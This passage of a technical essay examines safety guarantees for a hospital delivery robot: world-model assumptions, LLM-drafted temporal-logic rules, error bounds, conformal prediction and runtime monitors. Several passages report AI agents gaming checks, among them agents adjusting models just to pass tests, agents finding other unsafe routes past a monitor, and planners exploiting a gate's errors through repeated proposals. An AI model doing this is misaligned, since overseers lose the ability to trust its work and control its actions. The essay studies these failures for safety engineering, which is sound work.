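Even a cap of 4 m/s depends on a judgment about who is likely to be in a hospital. The fastest sprinters reach about 12.4 m/s, and a cap of 12.5 m/s would require the robot to react at more than 11 metres. An engineer who rejects that cap as absurd is probably right, but the reason is a judgment about hospital corridors, not physics, though anyone can at least read that judgment and dispute it.

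Wide sets make it harder to guarantee the other half of the specification, which says that the medicine eventually arrives. If the model allows people to stand anywhere for any length of time, a visitor may block the corridor forever, and no controller can guarantee delivery. The engineers have to assume that people eventually move aside. For a medicine robot, a sound bound on speed is worth driving at half speed and calling a nurse when blocked. A robot that has to work closely with people would have to give up much more, since almost any useful movement could hurt somebody who behaved badly enough.

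Uncertainty about the representation also reduces performance. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues' planner reached 72% of its reachable goals without a filter, but 48% of episodes ended in collisions with a wall or the block. With the filter that could not register the block, collisions fell to 4% of episodes, but the planner reached only 39% of its reachable goals. With better information from the separate safety encoder, it again reached 72%, and about 7% of episodes ended in collisions.

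Engineers can narrow the sets instead. They might model only staff as able to run and cap visitors at 1.5 m/s, but then the robot needs a classifier to tell staff from visitors. Or they might use a network that predicts where each person will be one second ahead, with an error set calibrated to 99%. The guarantee then depends on whose movements they recorded and whether the robot's presence changes how people walk. Both methods bring back the kind of learned judgment that leaving the sets wide was meant to avoid.

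### Weighing theories by evidence

Another reply, which Bengio has pursued, is to keep many theories of the world and weight each by the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he and a different group of colleagues derived bounds on the probability that an action causes harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory is true. The bound comes from searching for a cautious theory that is still plausible. A weighted average of the theories' predictions would not provide such a bound. If the true theory has a weight of 4% and predicts that harm is certain, while all the others predict none, the average risk is only 4%.

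In the corridor example, suppose the engineers consider two theories, that nobody runs and that one encounter in 1,000 involves someone running. They give the first a weight of 90% and the second 10%. After 1,000 encounters without a runner, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the second theory to about 3.9%. That theory is still plausible, so the robot should keep allowing for runners.

The engineers can use a result from probability theory to decide when to drop the running theory. If a theory is true, the chance that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting weight is at most δ. With δ at 1%, the engineers keep the running theory until its weight falls below 0.1%, which is 1% of its starting weight. This takes about 4,700 encounters without a runner. If one encounter in 1,000 does involve a runner, the chance of seeing none in 4,700 encounters is about 0.9%. With a probability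 of at least 99%, the true theory stays on the list, so the highest risk predicted by any theory on the list is an upper bound on the true risk.

This is an attractive answer to the planner's search for errors, because the robot can reject a plan under a pessimistic theory even if the plan looks best under the favourite one. It also handles the width of the sets better than a fixed cap, since the robot becomes less cautious only as evidence comes in. However, the argument depends on the true theory being on the list from the start with a weight above zero. If people on this ward run in groups whenever a particular alarm sounds, neither theory is true and the bound does not apply. The engineers must also compute the weights exactly, find the most pessimistic theory that remains, and already have a definition of harm.

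Computing exact weights is infeasible for any rich collection of theories, so Bengio's later Scientist AI proposal (2025) uses neural networks to approximate them. He and his colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation. But the result about falling weights holds because Bayes' rule produces the weights. It does not rule out a network reducing the weight of the running theory to almost nothing after one uneventful afternoon. The approximation is also likely to be worst for rare hazards, where there is least data to correct it. A planner that looks for actions the safety check will approve can then exploit these errors just as it exploits errors in a single model.

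Experiments with a cruder approximation suggest that the concern matters in practice. Engineers often train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data do not determine the answer. Seo and colleagues added this to a latent safety filter by counting any transition with too much disagreement as a failure. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the controller failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter, and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. Seo and colleagues calibrated the disagreement threshold on familiar transitions, so the statistical guarantee limits how often the filter flags something familiar, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar danger.

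Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed, a case they describe as "confidently wrong". With the same method on a simulated robot arm, the networks disagreed so often that the robot stalled.

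*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The paper studied a common type of latent model on four simulated control tasks. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the predicted path tended to drift back towards familiar ones, where the networks agreed, even as it moved further from the real system's behaviour. If the familiar states had high rewards, the predictions were also too optimistic. Models that work directly with positions and speeds usually become unstable in such cases, which at least makes the problem visible. The paper presents the drift itself as an observation rather than a firm finding.

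Cao and Bansal's own method uses observed errors instead of disagreement. At each step, the software compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, sized by recent errors, and uses the lowest V in that ball. This resembles the runtime monitor Ammann wanted, and the ball widens only when the model is predicting badly. In tests on a real robot arm tipping a tomato into a bin, with delayed camera images, the method prevented twice as many failures as its best rival.

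The accompanying theorem only loosely limits how often the error can exceed the radius. With the settings from the simulated arm, the limit is 47% of steps in a 100-step run and falls towards 30% in longer runs. This limit holds with 95% probability. Cao and Bansal state that the method reacts to errors and provides no formal guarantee of safety. The method also compares latent states, so a patient whom the encoder leaves out may produce no error.

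If a nurse runs along the corridor in plain view, it may be enough for the robot to react. At 15 camera readings a second, the rate in the tomato tests, she covers only 20 centimetres between readings, so the robot could soon detect that she is moving faster than predicted. If she runs out of a doorway, the robot has no earlier predictions about her to compare with its readings, and its safety depends on what the model already allowed for behind that door.

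## World models and specifications drafted by AI

A language model may have written the world model, including its assumptions about what could be behind a door, and may also have drafted the hospital's rule. Anyone who knows the notation can read these drafts, unlike a classifier or a neural simulator. If the world model contains the line "people enter the corridor only through doors", a nurse can object that patients also get out of beds parked along the wall. The choices the AI made using its judgment are visible on the page, but a reader may not realise that it could have chosen differently.

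These choices matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes how much work proofs used to take. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and its proofs run to around 165,000 lines. Adding one feature later took around a person-year of re-verification. Language models now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

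Checking a proof does not show that its specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, conclude that "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling" and the choice of assumptions. Some advocates of formal methods used to argue that the mathematics of specifications is easy, but Donaldson found writing them harder than that. Both views seem right about the robot, because each candidate rule below fits on one line but choosing between them is hard.

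### From a wish to a formula

Suppose the hospital manager types "The robot should slow down around people" and asks a language model to formalise it. The model must first choose predicates. It could use only *near* and *slow*, or add others, such as whether the person is moving or has seen the robot. Each predicate then needs a threshold. For *near*, the model must choose a distance, such as two metres, and a point on the robot to measure from. If the robot is 60 centimetres wide, measuring from its centre instead of its outer shell reduces the protected distance by 30 centimetres.

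The next choice is the logical form, which determines when the robot has to be slow and for how long. The rule may also need exceptions. A porter walking beside the robot to guide it would otherwise keep it at 0.5 m/s for the whole trip, so the model might exempt staff. Finally, the rule needs a scope, which determines whether it applies in lifts or while someone pushes the robot by hand.

A rule's scope also includes whether it covers single actions or whole tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of AI agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

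The finished formula shows the outcome of these decisions but not the alternatives. G (*near* → *slow*) looks the same whether the language model considered and rejected an exemption for porters or never considered one.

### Three formulas for one sentence

Here are three ways to formalise the manager's wish, with ∧ meaning "and":

1. G (*near* → *slow*): the robot is slow at every moment when a person is near.
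2. G (*near* → F *slow*): whenever a person is near, the robot is slow at that moment or some later one.
3. G ((*near* ∧ *moving*) → *slow*): the robot is slow at every moment when a person is near and moving.

| Behaviour | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows before reaching anyone and stays slow until they are gone | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Passes a seated patient at 1 m/s, then stops at the ward | Fails | Passes | Passes |
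| Passes a walking nurse at 1 m/s, then stops at the ward | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Passes a seated patient at 1 m/s and never slows again | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Formula 2 is close to worthless, although its English version, "once a person is near, the robot will slow down", sounds reasonable. A parked robot counts as slow, so any robot that ends its shift at the charging station satisfies the formula, however it drove on the way there. A time limit would help, such as requiring the robot to be slow within one second, but someone would have to choose the limit.

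The third formula is also easy to misstate in English. A manager might describe it as "the robot slows down only if the person is moving". Read literally, "only if" reverses the arrow and gives G (*slow* → *moving*), which forbids the robot to be slow unless somebody is moving. The robot would then have to pass a seated patient at more than 0.5 m/s, and parking in an empty room would break the rule.

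A cautious engineer might choose formula 1 because it is the strictest, and any robot that satisfies it also satisfies the other two. The drawback is that on a ward where patients sit along the corridor all day, formula 1 keeps the robot at walking-frame pace, while formula 3 doesn't. The hospital should decide whether seated patients need this protection, but when a language model returns only one of the three formulas, its output already settles the question.

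### Rules that nothing can break

A specification can also be true for a reason unrelated to safety. Suppose the world model records the distance between the centre of the robot and the centre of the person in millimetres, and the language model defines *near* as "distance at most 2". Their bodies keep the two centres at least 400 millimetres apart, so *near* is false in every state the robot can reach. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so G (*near* → *slow*) holds for every possible controller, including one that drives into people at full speed. The verifier reports a correct proof of this specification, which logicians call vacuously true.

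Engineers can test for this automatically. They can use the verifier to try to prove G ¬*near*, "nobody is ever near". If the proof succeeds, the rule never applies inside the model. They can also run the verifier on a reckless controller that ignores people. If the rule still holds, the rule is useless. This second test also exposes formula 2, as long as the reckless robot parks at the end of its shift.

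Milder errors pass both tests. If the language model had encoded the "2" as feet, *near* would apply within 61 centimetres. People do come that close, so the rule would not be vacuous, and the reckless controller would break it. The verifier would certify a robot that passes people at full speed with 70 centimetres between their centres. Someone who knows what the hospital wanted has to check the threshold to catch this error.

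### How often translations are wrong

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models translate English instructions into temporal logic. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the benchmark's reference formula. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, got 48% wrong with 20 worked examples in its prompt. In signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical signals, the error rate was 42% for formulas with at most two basic statements and 55% for those with four or more. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for a logic of spatial relations, got about 15% wrong, from 4% on the easiest instructions to 31% on the hardest.

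Another small model, fine-tuned on examples of the kind GPT-5.2 struggled with, had an error rate of only about 2%. It had probably learned the benchmark's conventions, since it is unlikely to understand English better than GPT-5.2. The benchmark also pairs 114 of its instructions with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get all of those right. Part of the 48% therefore comes from instructions that do not determine a single formula, rather than from misunderstanding. The hospital still has a problem, because its manager also has unstated conventions and is unlikely to supply thousands of worked translations to teach them.

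Dantas and colleagues report worse figures for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to software that solves them. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The survey includes work from as early as 2022, so current models may well do better. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main claims their lowest certainty rating. Language models usually get the syntax right even when they get the meaning wrong, and this pattern is more likely to last. A program that checks whether a formula is well formed will therefore accept most of the mistakes.

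### Withholding doubtful translations

Wang and colleagues' remedy is software that withholds a translation when it looks unreliable. It gives each draft two scores. For the first, one language model turns the formula back into English and another rates how well the result matches the original instruction, with a closer match scoring lower. For the second, the software generates five translations of the same instruction and measures what share fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. It accepts the draft only if the average of the two scores is below a threshold.

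The threshold comes from instructions with known answers. The user sets a budget, such as 10%, for translations that are both wrong and accepted, as a share of all instructions. With 200 known answers, the software picks the highest threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / 201 ≤ 0.10

This allows 19 accepted errors. If new instructions resemble the 200 statistically, the expected rate of accepted errors is at most 10%.

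With this budget, the software accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic. Because the budget is a share of all instructions, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding it. That is better than 48%, but few hospitals would install a rule that might be wrong that often. Results were much better for the spatial logic. On its hardest instructions, withholding about 23% of the translations cut accepted errors from 30.9% to 8.8% of all instructions, so nearly all the withheld translations were wrong. In linear temporal logic, which the hospital's rule uses, GPT-5.2 erred on 50% to 65% of instructions. The software could not meet the budget there and withheld every translation.

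The guarantee also depends on the mix of instructions. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold on the hardest signal-logic instructions and applied it to medium ones, accepted errors reached 15.1%, above the 10% limit. A filter meant to screen out unfamiliar instructions made no difference, because it classified the medium ones as familiar.

### Why drafts can agree on a mistake

One safeguard is to ask for several drafts and trust them if they agree. Suppose each of five independent drafts has a 52% chance of being right and a 12% chance of giving each of four wrong formulas. The chance that all five are right is 0.52⁵, or about 3.8%. The chance that all five give the same wrong formula is 4 × 0.12⁵, or about 0.01%. Five matching drafts would then be wrong about once in 380 cases.

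In Wang and colleagues' experiment on signal temporal logic, 77.8% of inconsistent translations contained errors, but so did 37.5% of matching ones, so agreement was weak evidence of correctness. The translations came from one model, which tends to resolve an ambiguous sentence the same way each time. If it interprets "around people" as two metres in one translation, it will probably do the same in the next.

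Adding more language models as judges did not help much. Wang and colleagues measured how often a score ranks a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would get 50%. Three ways of using a model as a judge each got about 63%, and the best average of such scores got only 66%, which suggests that the judges miss the same errors. Combining back-translation with repeated sampling got 71%, because the two methods fail on different cases.

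Models from different companies were also trained on many of the same textbooks and standards, so they may share defaults. Two of them might both omit porters from the robot's rule because published examples of such rules rarely mention porters. Matching drafts are therefore weaker evidence that the rule is right than the hospital might think. It is still worth collecting drafts from different models, and from a person who has not seen the others, and having a solver check whether they are equivalent, because each difference points to a choice that somebody should make deliberately.

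### World models written as text

An AI-drafted world model can be a short program that takes the current state and returns the possible next ones. Suppose a language model writes such a program from a month of corridor recordings and includes the rule "a person within three metres of the robot steps aside". If everyone in the recordings stepped aside, the program reproduces every recorded movement, but it may wrongly predict that a patient attached to a drip stand will step aside too.

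When a draft describes a computer system, engineers can test it against that system. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses AI coding agents to write models of databases and other complex software in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state can change. The agents also write invariants, which are statements that must hold in every state the system can reach. On their own, agents often produced models that omitted important behaviour and allowed states the real system never enters. They could also cheat by adjusting a model just to pass its test.

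Specula counters this with two checks. In trace validation, the agents run the real software, record what it does and test whether the model allows it. In model checking, a program explores the model's reachable states, up to a limit if there are too many, and looks for one that breaks an invariant. Trace validation catches models that allow too little, while model checking can expose models that allow too much. A corridor model in which people can walk through walls would pass trace validation, because it allows every recorded movement, but the model checker would soon report a collision with someone who had come through a wall. A model in which nobody ever leaves a doorway would pass model checking but fail trace validation on the first recording of someone walking out.

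When the model checker finds a violation, the fault may lie in the software, the model or the invariant, so Specula's agents try to reproduce each violation in the real software. If they cannot, they revise the model or the invariant and start again. Donaldson describes the same problem from when he first used a model checker as a student, when a failed check meant a bug in either the protocol or its specification.

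Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems, with Claude Opus 4.8 in the default configuration. They found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the actual code. They reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68 so far. These results are strong evidence that AI can draft formal models good enough to find real faults, but they are less informative about faults that the models miss. A model that allowed only what the recordings contain would pass both checks until someone recorded something new.

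The invariants are harder to test than the models, because running the software shows what it does but not what it should do. Cheng and colleagues found that agents often default to textbook invariants for well-known protocols, even where developers have deliberately departed from them. For example, the textbook rule is that an entry counts as committed only once most servers have saved it to permanent storage. MongoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, can be configured to report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster but protects less against data loss. Specula found this change in the project's revision history and replaced the textbook invariant with a weaker one.

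That was the right decision, since the developers had made the trade on purpose. But if developers had weakened a guarantee by accident, the same procedure could turn their mistake into a rule. An invariant that is too strict tends to get noticed because somebody investigates the violations it produces, whereas one that is too weak produces none. Specula requires its agents to cite the code, comment or bug report behind each invariant, which is a useful practice for any AI-drafted rule. With such a note, an auditor could see that the cap of 1.5 m/s came from a ward for the elderly.

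Hospitals are harder to model than databases in this respect. Specula's agents can read the software's source code and run it repeatedly. A hospital ward has no source code, and engineers cannot put a patient at risk to test a model's prediction that the patient will fall.

### A proof that did not expose the gap

An AI can also leave out a condition that the original request contained. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, tried a workflow in which people review the specification closely but don't read the AI-generated code. The example was a service that transfers money between bank accounts, and the main theorem was that a transfer never changes the total amount of money. The proof is simple because one balance falls by the amount the other gains.

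Attempting the proof was a useful way to review the specification. When Farchi asked for the proof, the AI first raised several problems, including that the specification left open whether a balance could become negative. Later the AI rewrote the specification as contracts in Z, a formal notation. The draft contract for a transfer named the sender and the source account but did not require the sender to own that account, so any user could have taken money from anyone else.

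The theorem remained true because theft moves money without changing the total. Farchi noticed the gap by reading the contract and restored the condition, which had been in the earlier specification. The omission would have been harder to see without that earlier text for comparison.

Another gap in the published specification is that it does not require the two accounts to be different. If someone transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account, the rules assign it two new balances, 70 and 130. The proof separates out "the two affected accounts", so it doesn't cover this case. A runtime check of the total would catch any money created this way only if a test included such a transfer.

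Farchi presents the work as a case study rather than a controlled experiment, and notes that nothing proves the generated code follows the specification. When scheduled transfers were added, the program grew from 106 lines to 265 while the theorem and its proof stayed the same. This stability makes the theorem easy to maintain, but it also shows how little of the service's behaviour the theorem constrains. Similarly, a proof that the robot always slows near people would still hold if the draft left out the requirement to deliver each medicine to the right patient.

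### Questions that separate candidate rules

The hospital manager may be unable to choose between three formulas but have a firm opinion about what the robot should do. Software can find a behaviour that some of the formulas allow and others forbid, then ask her about it. It could ask, "The robot passes a seated patient at full speed, then stops at the ward. Is that acceptable?" If she says no, that rules out formulas 2 and 3. If she says yes, that rules out formula 1, and a second question about a walking nurse separates the other two.

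*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a systematic version of this. The software lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far and picks one as its current hypothesis. It then takes a rival from the list, constructs a sequence of events that satisfies one formula but not the other, and asks the user to judge it. Each answer eliminates one of the pair, along with every other formula that conflicts with the answer. If no sequence separates the two, they are equivalent, and the software drops the rival without asking the user.

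In their example, a robot picks up and delivers objects, and the user wants a delivery after each pickup and before the next. At one stage, the software's hypothesis requires only that a delivery follow each pickup at some later time. The software asks about a sequence of two pickups and then one delivery, which the hypothesis allows. The user rejects the sequence, which rules out the hypothesis. The software also asked whether something required was missing, and the user replied that a delivery should follow a pickup. The software reached the intended formula after 16 judgments with that hint, compared with 20 without it.

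Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the software compared all the candidates, it identified every target. This took an average of 6.2 questions beyond an initial ten labelled sequences, or 2.5 when the software used only sequences that could occur in a given environment. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no lasting harm if the software used them only to decide which candidates to consider first.

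This seems the most promising of the automatic remedies because it shows the user a hidden choice as a concrete case. It also works no matter how many language models prefer the same wrong formula, as long as the right one is on the list. However, the user in these experiments was a program that knew the target and judged every sequence correctly. A real manager might misread a question or answer carelessly, and a single wrong judgment would remove the intended rule, because the software discards every formula that conflicts with an answer.

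The list of predicates is also fixed before the questions begin. If it contains only *near*, *slow* and *moving*, the software can ask about every combination of them, but it will never ask about a wheelchair or a porter. The manager would have to think of those herself, and she is more likely to do so while watching the robot on the ward than while answering the software's questions.

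## Adding up the errors of learned parts

The hospital robot may depend on a camera classifier, a network that predicts movement, and a rule drafted by a language model. A manager deciding whether to allow it on the ward needs one figure for the risk. For the classifier and the movement network, engineers can get that figure by adding the measured error rates to the risk that the verifier proved.

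### From a proof in the model to a risk on the ward

Suppose the verifier has proved that, inside the world model, the robot breaks G (*near* → *slow*) with probability at most p during a run of H steps. The proof treats *near* as always correct. Two more numbers describe the learned parts:

- ε is the largest gap, in any state, between the true probabilities of what happens next and the modelled ones. The usual measure of this gap is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If people break into a run in one step out of 100,000 and the model contains no running, ε is at least 0.00001.
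- m is the chance, at any one step, that someone is near and the classifier misses them.

Now imagine the real robot next to a copy that lives inside the model and always sees correctly. A gap of at most ε means that the two can be paired so that they move to the same state with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so over H steps the pair separates with probability at most Hε. For the same reason, the classifier misses someone at some step with probability at most Hm. If neither happens, the real robot breaks the rule only when its copy does. Therefore

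real risk ≤ p + Hε + Hm

(False alarms need no term as long as the proof also covers a robot that slows down for no reason.)

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a slightly smaller bound for the dynamics, 1 − (1 − ε)^H, and showed that it cannot be improved in general. The bound holds for any temporal-logic property with a deadline, including "the medicine arrives within H steps". Their theorem pairs only states with the same labels, which amounts to assuming a perfect labelling function, so the classifier's errors need a separate term.

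If p = 0.000001, H = 1,000, ε = 0.00001 and m = 0.0001, the dynamics add 0.01 to the bound and the classifier adds 0.1, for a total of 0.110001. The proved risk p is about one part in 110,000 of that total. At ten steps a second, this trip lasts 100 seconds. Reducing p to zero would only lower the total to 0.11, while a classifier with a tenth of the misses would lower it to about 0.02. After about 9,100 steps, or fifteen minutes of driving, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. To keep the learned parts' share of the risk to one in a million per 100-second trip, ε + m would have to be about one in a billion.

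The true risk may be much lower than 0.11, since the sum counts every miss as a violation, even if the robot was already driving slowly. The sum also counts fifty misses in a row on the same patient as fifty chances of a violation rather than one. Engineers can tighten the bound by counting encounters instead of steps. If a trip includes five encounters and the classifier fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, its term drops from 0.1 to 0.0005.

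Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler estimate in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. For the robot's dynamics this gives a risk of 0.00995, almost the same as Hε. The estimate has no p, because it assumes a full proof, and it has no separate term for the classifier. An engineer can count the classifier's misses among the world model's errors, which raises ε to 0.00011 and the risk to 0.104. Leaving them out would give a reported risk of about 1%, roughly a tenth of the bound.

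### Why a wrong rule has no term

All three numbers measure departures from a standard the engineers have fixed, so a mistake in the standard itself does not affect them. If *near* means two feet instead of two metres, as in the earlier example, p, ε and m could all be zero. The robot would still fail almost every time it passes someone, rather than only at a rare step.

Engineers could add a term for the chance that the robot hurts someone while obeying the formula. To estimate it, they would need a way to recognise harm that does not depend on the formula. Incident reports are one way, but they arrive after the harm and include only what staff notice. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying the system against several specifications or a probability distribution over them. If the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the formula is wrong, she can add 0.05 to the total. This is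 probably better than adding nothing, but the 5% is her opinion, and trips in which the robot obeys the formula cannot confirm it.

### How many tests a small error needs

Engineers must justify the values of ε and m in the example. Suppose a classifier misses people at a true rate r. The chance that it has no misses in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If engineers see no miss in n trials, they can therefore be 95% confident that r is at most about 3/n.

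Showing that m is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. A limit of 0.00001 takes about 300,000, and one in a billion would take three billion. The trials must be independent. A camera can record 30,000 frames in under an hour, but most will show the same few people. If engineers count each encounter as one trial and the robot passes 200 people a day, 30,000 trials take 150 days. A single miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, according to the general formula in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), so the engineers would then need about 47,000 trials to reach 0.0001. Even a perfect record does not bound ε, which is the largest gap in any state, including states the robot never visited during the tests.

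If the robot completes 26 independent trips without breaking the rule, and someone checks the distances without relying on its camera, the hospital can be 95% confident that the risk per trip is below 0.11. This much cruder test takes perhaps a day and gives the same figure as the proof combined with the two error rates. The longer method still has advantages. It shows that the classifier is the part to improve, and some of its measurements remain usable when engineers change the controller. But including a theorem in the calculation does not by itself make the total bound strong.

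Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and so probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is weak, because a car that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of passing. They add that human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and that developers should *assume* conditions will shift. These are good arguments against relying on tests alone, and they apply equally to the tests that supply ε and m.

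### Conformal prediction

Some errors have a size as well as a rate. If a network predicts where a visitor will be in one second, engineers want a distance that the error rarely exceeds. Conformal prediction provides one without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed.

Suppose engineers have recorded four errors and are about to see a fifth. If the fifth is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the five places when they are sorted by size, so the chance that it is the largest is one in five. With n recorded errors, the chance that the next one exceeds all of them is at most 1/(n + 1). More generally, to keep the error level at α, engineers sort the n recorded errors and take number

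k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the threshold. For α = 1 in 10,000 and n = 9,999, k is 9,999, so the threshold is the largest error on record. With one case fewer, k would be larger than n. The threshold is then infinite, as Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, spell out, and the predicted region is the whole hospital.

With 9,999 cases, the level of 1 in 10,000 is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, and the error rate for their own set may be higher. To be 95% confident that the level holds for their own set, they need about 30,000 cases, as with the 3/n rule. If the threshold applies to single steps, the chances of error also add up over a trip, and 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 10 after 1,000 steps. Binny and Dixit avoid this by recording only the largest error in each complete run, so that the threshold covers the whole run,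 but each calibration case is then an entire trip.

### When the controller changes the data

The argument about sorted errors requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to come in any order. The robot can break this condition by using the result. Suppose engineers calibrate the predictor while the robot drives down the middle of the corridor, then use the threshold to make the robot keep more distance from visitors. Visitors who used to step aside now walk straight on, or hesitate because they cannot tell where the robot is going. The new errors come from a situation that the old data did not include.

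Binny and Dixit measured the effect in a simulation of three vehicles that avoid one another. They wanted the true position to fall outside the predicted region at most 10% of the time, but after a single calibration on 1,000 runs, it did so 40.4% of the time. When they split the same number of runs into four rounds, and retrained and recalibrated the predictor after each, the rate fell to 7.1%. Recalibrating without retraining gave 11.0%, and the regions started to change again when the researchers ran more rounds. With two vehicles, a single calibration erred in the opposite direction. The rate was 0.3% against a target of 15%, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. The direction of the error is therefore hard to guess in advance.

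A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about how much people react. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) assume a limit on how far a pedestrian's path can shift when the car changes its controls by a given amount. After each calibration, they widen the predicted region by that limit times the planned change in controls. In their simulation, the target was to keep the pedestrian inside the region in 90% of runs. With a single calibration, the pedestrian stayed inside in almost no runs. Recalibrating without the extra margin also brought the rate close to zero in the early rounds before it recovered. With the margin, the method met the target throughout, but the region's radius was about 0.78 units, compared with 0.54 for the single calibration.

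This solves the circularity, provided the limit is right. In the simulation, the researchers wrote the equation for the pedestrian's reactions. On a ward, someone would have to estimate how sharply a confused patient might react to a robot that changes course, and a limit estimated from calm visitors could be far too low. The method also has to start from a region already known to be safe.

Other approaches have similar gaps. Engineers can reweight old data to match new conditions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that this requires comparing the two distributions, which is very difficult for data such as camera images. Its method limits how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe. Adaptive methods adjust the threshold after each error, but *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that they generally give no probabilistic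 guarantee for the controlled system.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out that a new controller changes how often the robot meets each situation but need not change how often a classifier errs *within* a situation. Error rates measured separately for each state, as in a confusion matrix, therefore still hold under a new controller, whereas a conformal guarantee may not. Either may fail if the surroundings change, such as under new lighting. Scarbro and Mangal allow for some of this change by giving each error rate an interval. Their software permits an action only if it is safe enough under every set of rates within the intervals, but the version with a proof was too slow for their largest models.

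The distinction depends on how finely engineers describe a state. Suppose "person near" covers both standing nurses and patients on the floor. If the controller sends the robot out at night, the robot may meet more patients on the floor, and the error rate for "person near" then rises even though neither the classifier nor the ward has changed.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Since measured error rates leave a gap, engineers often add protection that works while the robot is running. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unverified controller drives the system and a simple verified controller takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region. For the hospital robot, the simple controller could slow to 0.5 m/s and hold that speed. A safe fallback is harder to design for an aircraft, which cannot stop and wait for help.

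A monitor triggers the switch to the fallback. If it compares incoming data with the world model's predictions, as Ammann proposed, a departure from the model exposes the robot only until the fallback has slowed it down. Without a monitor, the proof would not cover the rest of the trip after a single departure.

The monitor can greatly reduce the earlier total. Suppose it catches 99% of departures from the model in time, which reduces the dynamics term from 0.01 to 0.0001. Suppose it also uses a separate sensor that detects 99% of the people the classifier misses, which reduces the classifier term from 0.1 to 0.001. The total then falls from 0.11 to about 0.0011. But if the monitor relies on the same camera classifier to detect people, it detects none of the missed people, and the total is still about 0.1.

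*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes it as common practice for vision-based monitors to work from a learned summary of the camera images and never observe the true state. Kapoor and colleagues' monitor also uses learned predicates to evaluate its rules. Separate sensors help only to the extent that their failures are independent. If two detectors each miss one person in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million cases. If a tenth of each detector's failures have a shared cause, such as a patient lying flat under a blanket, both fail about once in 100,000 cases, which is a thousand times as often. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) requires a safety case to examine shared sensors, and to show that the system detects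 hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep it safe.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out what a run-time gate can guarantee when it cannot observe the true state. The gate takes proposed actions from any source, including a neural network, and either admits them or switches to a verified fallback. They bound the risk by the sum of the probabilities that the true state lies outside the gate's set of possible states, that the gate wrongly admits an action, and that the design-time proof fails. The proposing network does not appear in the sum, so engineers can replace it without a new safety argument. Perception errors still contribute to the first probability.

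Wan and colleagues warn that errors add up when a gate tests one proposal at a time. If the gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, a planner that keeps proposing unsafe actions has a 40% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. They therefore require the gate to certify a whole set of actions at once.

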